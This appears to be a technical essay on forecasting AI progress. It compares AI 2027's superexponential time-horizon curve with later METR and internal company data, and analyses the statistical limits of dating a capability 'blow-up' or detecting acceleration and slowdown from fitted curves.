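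In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model. The model relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, so a slowdown in investment would delay the doublings. Each doubling can still be easier than the last, which now means that it requires less additional compute. The first version put the full automation of coding several years later than the 2025 forecast had, mainly because it used a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one of METR's researchers has since published a simplified version of the model.

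The AI 2027 team's timelines are again fairly short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counts the team's recent update among the forecasts that a singularity will come fairly soon. Cotra's naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic gives much shorter timelines than the team has projected.

### The 2025 curve against later measurements

AI 2027 uses the 80% horizon, which was about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR measured 25 minutes for GPT-5 (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A commenter on that post called the GPT-5 result strong evidence against the superexponential model, because the line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of 2025.

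However, the graph was much steeper than the curve described above. That curve starts at 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months and each later doubling 10% shorter than the last. It gives a horizon of about 35 minutes at GPT-5's release and 80 minutes at the end of 2025. GPT-5 was below this curve too, but METR's intervals are too wide for the gap to refute it. titotal also criticized the mismatch between the graph and the model, which means that anyone scoring the forecast has to specify which of the two they are using.

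A year later, benchmark results were above the 10% curve. Naam converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, while the 10% curve gives about seven hours. The conversion extrapolates well beyond the tasks METR could measure reliably, so the estimate may be far off, but it would have to be nearly four times too high for the real horizon to match the curve.

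Naam makes the estimate to show how badly it describes real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models complete tasks inside the companies. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's. The 26.7 hours is 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google one. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

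Naam addresses the objection that some internal tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% reliability overall, which cuts the horizon to a quarter under METR's formula with β = 1. Shrinking it a hundredfold would require the impossible share to be almost exactly 20%, which would be quite a coincidence. Differences between tidy test tasks and messy real ones seem likely to explain most of the gap. If so, the forecasts predicted benchmark results fairly well but were much worse at predicting what AI could do in an ordinary day's research.

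A third comparison is the speed of research. Mowshowitz places the roughly twofold acceleration METR found at Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. This is hard to reconcile with a nine- or twelve-minute horizon unless AI can greatly speed up research without reliably finishing long tasks alone. That might be possible if people check its work and retry failed tasks, or if Anthropic's models are well ahead of its competitors'.

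### Curves fitted to other AI data

Researchers have also fitted curves to broader records of AI's development, and some of these level off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, count the notable AI systems that existed each year from 1950 to 2023. AI has gone through several waves of enthusiasm, so they model the total as a starting value plus a sum of S-shaped logistic curves:

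L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ when it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ. According to their fit, the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental innovation. Counts of AI papers gave similar dates. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

This conclusion follows from the formula. Every term in the sum has a finite ceiling, so L(t) can never exceed a₀ plus the sum of the ceilings, and the model cannot have a critical time whatever data it is fitted to.

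The date of the peak is also uncertain, because it comes after the last data point. When a logistic curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its relative growth rate has fallen by only 10%, which would be hard to see in yearly counts. The counts measure activity more than capability. GPT-2 and GPT-4 each add one system to the total, although GPT-4 can do much more. If companies built fewer but much better systems, the curve would flatten while AI progress accelerated.

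A 2026 joke makes the opposite choice of formula. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fits hyperbolas to five series and displays a countdown to the millisecond. The series are scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of papers that mention "emergent" AI behaviour. For each series, the curve is

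x(t) = k/(t* − t) + c

Pedersen is joking but uses a sensible test, accepting a date only if the fit is best at some finite t* and gets worse on either side. When t* is very far away, the fitted curve is almost a straight line over any short period. If the data are roughly linear, the fit therefore keeps improving as t* moves later, and the "critical time" is just the latest date that the search allows.

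Of the five series, only the count of papers passes the test, and it alone determines the critical time, which falls on a Tuesday in 2034. If Pedersen removes the paper count, the date moves to the edge of the search range. When a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date didn't change by even a millisecond. The Copilot series has only two data points, so a hyperbola fits it perfectly whatever the date.

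Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is heading for infinity. The claim about excitement fairly describes the fit, but the claim about machines doesn't follow. An MMLU score can't exceed 100%, so it couldn't approach infinity however capable the models became. Pedersen also fitted the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line there means that the amount of text a dollar buys is growing exponentially.

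## How precisely a critical time can be estimated

A forecaster who fits a curve to AI data has to guess both the growth law and its parameters. Even if capability does follow a power law, as the forecaster guessed, and ε and the current growth rate are known exactly, the critical time is still uncertain when progress depends on discoveries, because their timing is unpredictable.

### Improvements that arrive at random

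Li and colleagues replace smooth growth with separate improvements. Each one multiplies A by 1 + h, and the next arrives after a random wait. The average arrival rate is proportional to A^ε, so each improvement speeds up later ones by a factor of ρ = (1 + h)^ε. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good.

The waits are exponentially distributed, which means that the chance of an arrival tomorrow doesn't depend on how long the wait has already lasted. About 5% of waits last more than three times the average. If q₀ is the arrival rate at the start, the time to blow-up is

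T = e₀/q₀ + e₁/(q₀ρ) + e₂/(q₀ρ²) + …

where e₀, e₁, e₂ and so on are independent random numbers that average 1. If ε is positive, this sum is finite with probability one.

The table uses ε = 0.39 and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. With these values, the smooth power law blows up after 16.65 months.

| Size of each improvement | First one expected after | Average time to blow-up | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of blow-up within a year |
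|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | 1 in 9 trillion |
| 10% | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| doubling | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| tenfold | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If each discovery is a 1% improvement, the blow-up date depends on hundreds of short waits between discoveries, and the longer-than-average waits mostly cancel the shorter ones. If each is a doubling, the first wait alone accounts for 42% of the variance in the date, and the first three for 80%. The distribution also has a longer tail of late dates, because one slow discovery at the start is enough to delay blow-up by a year, while an early blow-up needs several quick discoveries in a row.

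The average blow-up date gets later as the improvements get bigger, because the growth rate can't rise until the next improvement arrives. But bigger improvements also make a very early blow-up more likely.

Real improvements vary in size, which makes the date harder to predict. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given average date and initial arrival rate, improvements of equal size give the narrowest spread of dates. If every improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation is 37% of the average. In one of their examples with mixed sizes, it would be 49% for the same average.

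The narrow range in the first row of the table depends on the waits being independent. AI research seems to consist mostly of small gains, which fits that row, but a chip shortage or the exhaustion of a popular method would slow hundreds of small improvements at once, and those delays wouldn't cancel out.

The size of an improvement also can't be read directly from data. Seventy improvements of 1% double A, and so does one big discovery, but the total wait for the seventy typically varies by about 12%, while the wait for a single discovery typically varies by 100%. A record showing only when A doubled would have to cover many doublings to reveal the difference.

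### Why the forecast doesn't sharpen

In this model, the forecast of the critical time becomes more precise in absolute terms as that time approaches, but not relative to the time left. After any improvement, the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every wait shortened by the same factor, so the range of possible dates shrinks in proportion to the time remaining.

When A grows in doublings, the average time left until blow-up is 19 months at the start, and the 95th percentile is 3.3 times the 5th. After nine doublings, the average is 1.67 months and the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.85 and 2.8 months, so the ratio is still 3.3. An observer who knows every parameter and has watched A grow 512-fold can't tell whether blow-up is under four weeks away or nearly three months away.

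Between doublings, the expected time left stays constant, so the forecast date moves one day later each day. When a doubling occurs, the expected time left drops by 24% and the forecast date moves earlier. If the first doubling takes exactly the expected 4.5 months, the forecast slips from month 19 to month 23.5, then returns to month 19.

More data can improve estimates of unknown parameters, but it can't remove this uncertainty, which comes from random events that haven't happened yet.

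### Telling acceleration from steady growth

Detecting that growth is accelerating is easier than dating the blow-up. Li and colleagues consider an observer who records the wait before each improvement and must then decide whether improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which means exponential growth, or each one raises the rate by a factor of ρ. They calculate how many improvements the observer must see to keep the chance of error to at most 5% under either hypothesis.

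| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time taken | Gain in A by then | Average time left (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6-fold | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17-fold | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 512-fold | 1.7 months (0.85 to 2.8) |
| tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000-fold | 0.3 months (0.08 to 0.64) |

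With 1% improvements, the observer can recognise acceleration when the growth rate is about 66% above its initial value, but with doublings, the observer cannot be confident until progress is 11 times as fast.

Small improvements help because evidence grows faster than the number of improvements. After n improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate has risen by nℓ, where ℓ = ln ρ. Each wait provides evidence roughly proportional to the square of that rise, so the total evidence is proportional to ℓ²n³. The number of improvements needed to reach a given amount of evidence is therefore proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by an eighth as much, the observer needs four times as many improvements, and the total rise needed is half as large.

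Li and colleagues chose conditions that favour the observer, who knows the initial arrival rate and exactly how much each improvement would raise it. Any acceleration starts with the first observation rather than at an unknown time. The observer also makes a single decision, after a number of improvements fixed in advance. Someone who ran the test after every improvement and stopped at the first alarm would have a false alarm rate above 5%.

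Relaxing these conditions means more observations are needed. If the initial rate is unknown, the observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, according to a calculation that Li and colleagues haven't fully proved. With 1% improvements, the observer would decide after roughly nine months instead of 6.6. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown and could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of observations is enough, because a slight enough acceleration looks just like steady growth.

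The observer also sees every improvement at the moment it takes effect, whereas METR's data consist of occasional noisy measurements of finished models. Even counting new ideas can be ambiguous. Li and colleagues mention a collection of 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, that OpenAI released in October 2026. The maintainers withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Depending on the definition, the release contained 722, 719 or 372 new ideas, and it isn't clear how many would speed up AI research.

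### Why the average wait can be infinite

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows ε. In practice, ε is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, λ and β, which makes it sensitive to errors in either. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the smooth power law blows up after 16.65 months. Lowering λ by 5% reduces ε to 0.32 and delays blow-up to 20.3 months, while raising λ by 5% brings it forward to 14.1 months.

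Values of ε just above zero also cause a problem, because they make the critical time very distant. The wait is 1/(εg), where g is the current growth rate, so it is longer than t whenever ε is positive but below 1/(gt). If the forecaster's probability density for ε isn't zero at ε = 0, the chance of a wait longer than t is roughly proportional to 1/t for large t, so doubling t only halves that chance.

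That is slow enough to make the average wait infinite, even if the forecaster is certain that ε is positive, which guarantees blow-up. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a prior for r based on one published estimate, whose 90% interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094. The prior gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

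Waits of 10 to 20 years have a probability of a little under 4% in this example, so they add more than four months to the average. Waits of 20 to 40 years are about half as likely but twice as long, so they add about the same amount. Waits of 40 to 80 years and every later doubling do too, so the sum grows without limit.

The average wait is infinite, but if r is above 1, there is a 50% chance that blow-up happens within 17.3 months. Including the 26% chance that r is at most 1 and blow-up never happens, the chance of blow-up is 37% within 17.3 months and 69% within ten years. These probabilities are a much better summary than an average date.

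The infinite average also depends on allowing extremely small values of ε. If values between 0 and 0.01 could be ruled out, the wait could be no longer than 54 years, and the average would be finite. But a power law with ε = 0.01 is almost an exponential, and measurements of AI progress are far too imprecise to rule it out.

### Fitting the critical time and the exponent together

A forecaster who doesn't know ε or g has to estimate both from the growth of A, and an error in one can offset an error in the other. Suppose A follows the usual power law with ε = 0.39 and an initial growth rate of 15.4% per month, so that it grows about 3.1-fold in six months. A second power law with ε = 0.2 and an initial growth rate of 17.1% per month gives the same total growth. The two curves never differ by more than about 3% over those six months, but their critical times are very different.

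| Gain in A | ε = 0.39 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 months | 10.8 months |
| 100 times | 13.9 months | 17.6 months |
| infinite | 16.65 months | 29.3 months |

With data accurate to within a few percent, one could date the tenfold gain to within about a month, but the critical time would still be uncertain by more than a year. METR's time horizons have far larger errors.

The same problem arises when physicists model a financial bubble as a price that accelerates towards a critical time, with oscillations that get faster on the way. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) finds that the critical time is among the parameters that least affect the quality of the fit. Small changes in the data can therefore change its estimated value greatly, and adding or removing a single data point can sometimes change whether the fit detects a bubble.

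Analysts often try to measure the uncertainty in a critical time by changing where the data start and end, refitting the model, and collecting the fitted dates. According to the 2010 paper, the spread of these dates mostly reflects how loosely the data constrain the critical time, and nothing guarantees that it is a meaningful probability distribution. That objection seems right, and it applies to any error bar obtained this way.

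Precision improves closer to the critical time, so physicists who study phase transitions measure as near to the critical point as they can. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* uses this to answer a critic who found that the oscillations lost their statistical significance without the last year of data, arguing that the critic had discarded the most relevant 15%. This reasonably defends the model as a description of past crashes, but a forecaster who wants to give a year's warning has to do so without that last year of data.

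The same paper argues that the oscillations help locate the critical time more accurately, because a fit can lock on to them. A Good process with equal improvements does have such oscillations on average, but they would be too small to help. Li and colleagues calculate that if each improvement doubles A, with ε = 0.39, the relative size of the oscillations is about 3 parts in a quadrillion (10^15). It reaches 11% only if each improvement multiplies A by about 370, which makes progress ten times as fast.

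A good fit can also give a specific date for the blow-up of a quantity that can't become infinite. Bellina and colleagues discuss hyperbolas fitted to the rate of milestones in the history of the universe and life, such as the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. One list of milestones gives a critical time of 2029 and another gives 2027. The agreement is weak evidence, since the lists describe largely the same history. Bellina and colleagues warn against using their fitted parameters for long-term prediction, because milestones are separate events and a continuous curve describes them less and less well as the critical time approaches.

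### What no finite record can settle

Detecting acceleration is not the same as detecting a blow-up. The observer in the earlier test compares a power law with an exponential, but other laws accelerate too. Suppose the growth rate is not gA^0.39 but

g(1 + 0.5 ln A)

with A = 1 at the start. While A grows 3.6-fold, which is when an observer of 1% improvements can recognise acceleration, the two growth rates never differ by more than 3%. The power law takes 6.6 months to get there and the other law takes 6.5. The power law reaches infinity at 16.65 months. By then, the other law has multiplied A by only about 180, and it stays finite forever because it is a double exponential.

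More data would separate these two laws, but some other law without a blow-up would always match the power law over the measured period. That is why, as Ord points out, we can't determine from local measurements alone whether the blow-up condition holds.

Ord suggests also looking at how measured returns have changed and at how far the generation time could fall. Neither provides certainty, but engineers might be able to estimate the limit on generation time from what they know about the technology rather than by extending a curve. For example, an estimate of the shortest possible training run would give some information about levels of A that nobody has reached.

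A tiny difference in the growth law can determine whether a curve blows up, and measurements of AI capability are rough. If the measured returns are near the threshold for blow-up, Ord expects it to be extremely difficult to tell what will happen next. This is awkward for AI companies' internal evaluations and for regulators, who might want a clear test of whether an explosion has begun.

### Early data say little about a slowdown

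People who expect growth to level off have a similar problem. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts based on S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, such as the logistic. These curves are steepest at the inflection point and level off at a ceiling, L. Forecasters use them for epidemics, new technologies and oil production, and the curves often fit past data very well.

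Sandberg and his coauthors write the general growth law as

dy/dt = k H(y) y

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a damping factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y rises to L. Early data reveal k, because H is still close to 1. The ceiling and the inflection point depend on how H behaves later.

In one of their examples, H is exactly 1 until y reaches half of L, then falls in a straight line to 0. Growth is exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even infinitely many error-free measurements before then would reveal nothing about L. In the ordinary logistic curve, H starts to fall immediately, and three perfect measurements determine the whole curve. But choosing a logistic only because it makes L calculable gives what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

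When logistic curves were fitted to a simulated epidemic's case numbers at different dates, they kept placing the inflection point close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived, around day 20. Estimates of the ceiling have a related bias and tend towards about twice the current level. In a separate pair of simulations, people differed in immunity and incubation period. The two epidemics were indistinguishable for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

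In a further test, Sandberg and colleagues took five measurements from a known logistic curve before its inflection point, each with a typical error of 0.05, and used them to estimate the curve's ceiling, which was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate.

This result looks better than it is, because Sandberg and colleagues assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, so an estimate that learned nothing from the data would have averaged exactly 1. The first three points on the true curve are also smaller than the typical error. The test shows that knowledge of the mechanism can change the answer, but it is weaker evidence of how accurate a single forecast would be. Sandberg and colleagues caution that the uncertainty in one trial is far larger than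 the averages suggest.

The record of real forecasts is more persuasive. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have predicted an imminent world peak ever since, but production has kept rising. A July 2020 paper used a logistic model to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but there had been at least ten times as many by September 2021.

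These failures are a reason to doubt forecasts of a near slowdown that rest on fitting an S-curve to AI progress, but they don't show that the slowdown is far away. The early part of a hyperbola gives no more information about a ceiling than the early part of a logistic does, so a good hyperbolic fit is no evidence that the ceiling is high. Sandberg and colleagues recommend relying on knowledge of the underlying process, such as the size of the population that a disease could infect. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on electrical power or chip production.

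### Planning by the doubling time

Blow-up models can still be useful over a limited range. Ord judges such a model by whether it predicts growth in that range better than equally simple alternatives and explains why growth is speeding up.

The comparison between ε = 0.39 and ε = 0.2 supports this defence. Six months of data were enough to predict the next threefold gain fairly well, even though the critical time remained extremely uncertain. Most decisions about AI concern the next few doublings, which a forecaster can usefully predict without knowing whether the curve ever reaches infinity.

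Li and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current expected doubling time instead of a calendar date, because in their model the time left before blow-up, measured in expected doubling times, always has the same distribution. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare and wants a 95% chance of finishing before blow-up. If progress comes in doublings and ε is 0.39, it has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. It would already be too late in the illustration that starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months. If progress comes in 1% improvements instead, the threshold is about 3.5 months.

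Using the doubling time still requires a model, because the right threshold depends on ε and on the size of the improvements. But people can measure the doubling time now and revise the plan as it changes. Two of the policies that Chan and colleagues propose also depend on a rate rather than a date. They want AI companies to report the pace of AI progress, and they suggest a possible speed limit on the growth of capabilities.

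A measured doubling time is always out of date, and the delay matters most when growth is accelerating. On the smooth power law with ε = 0.39, the doubling time at month 9 is about 2.1 months, but an average over the previous six months would give 2.8. A government that waited for the measured value to fall to its threshold would start late, so it should set the threshold higher.
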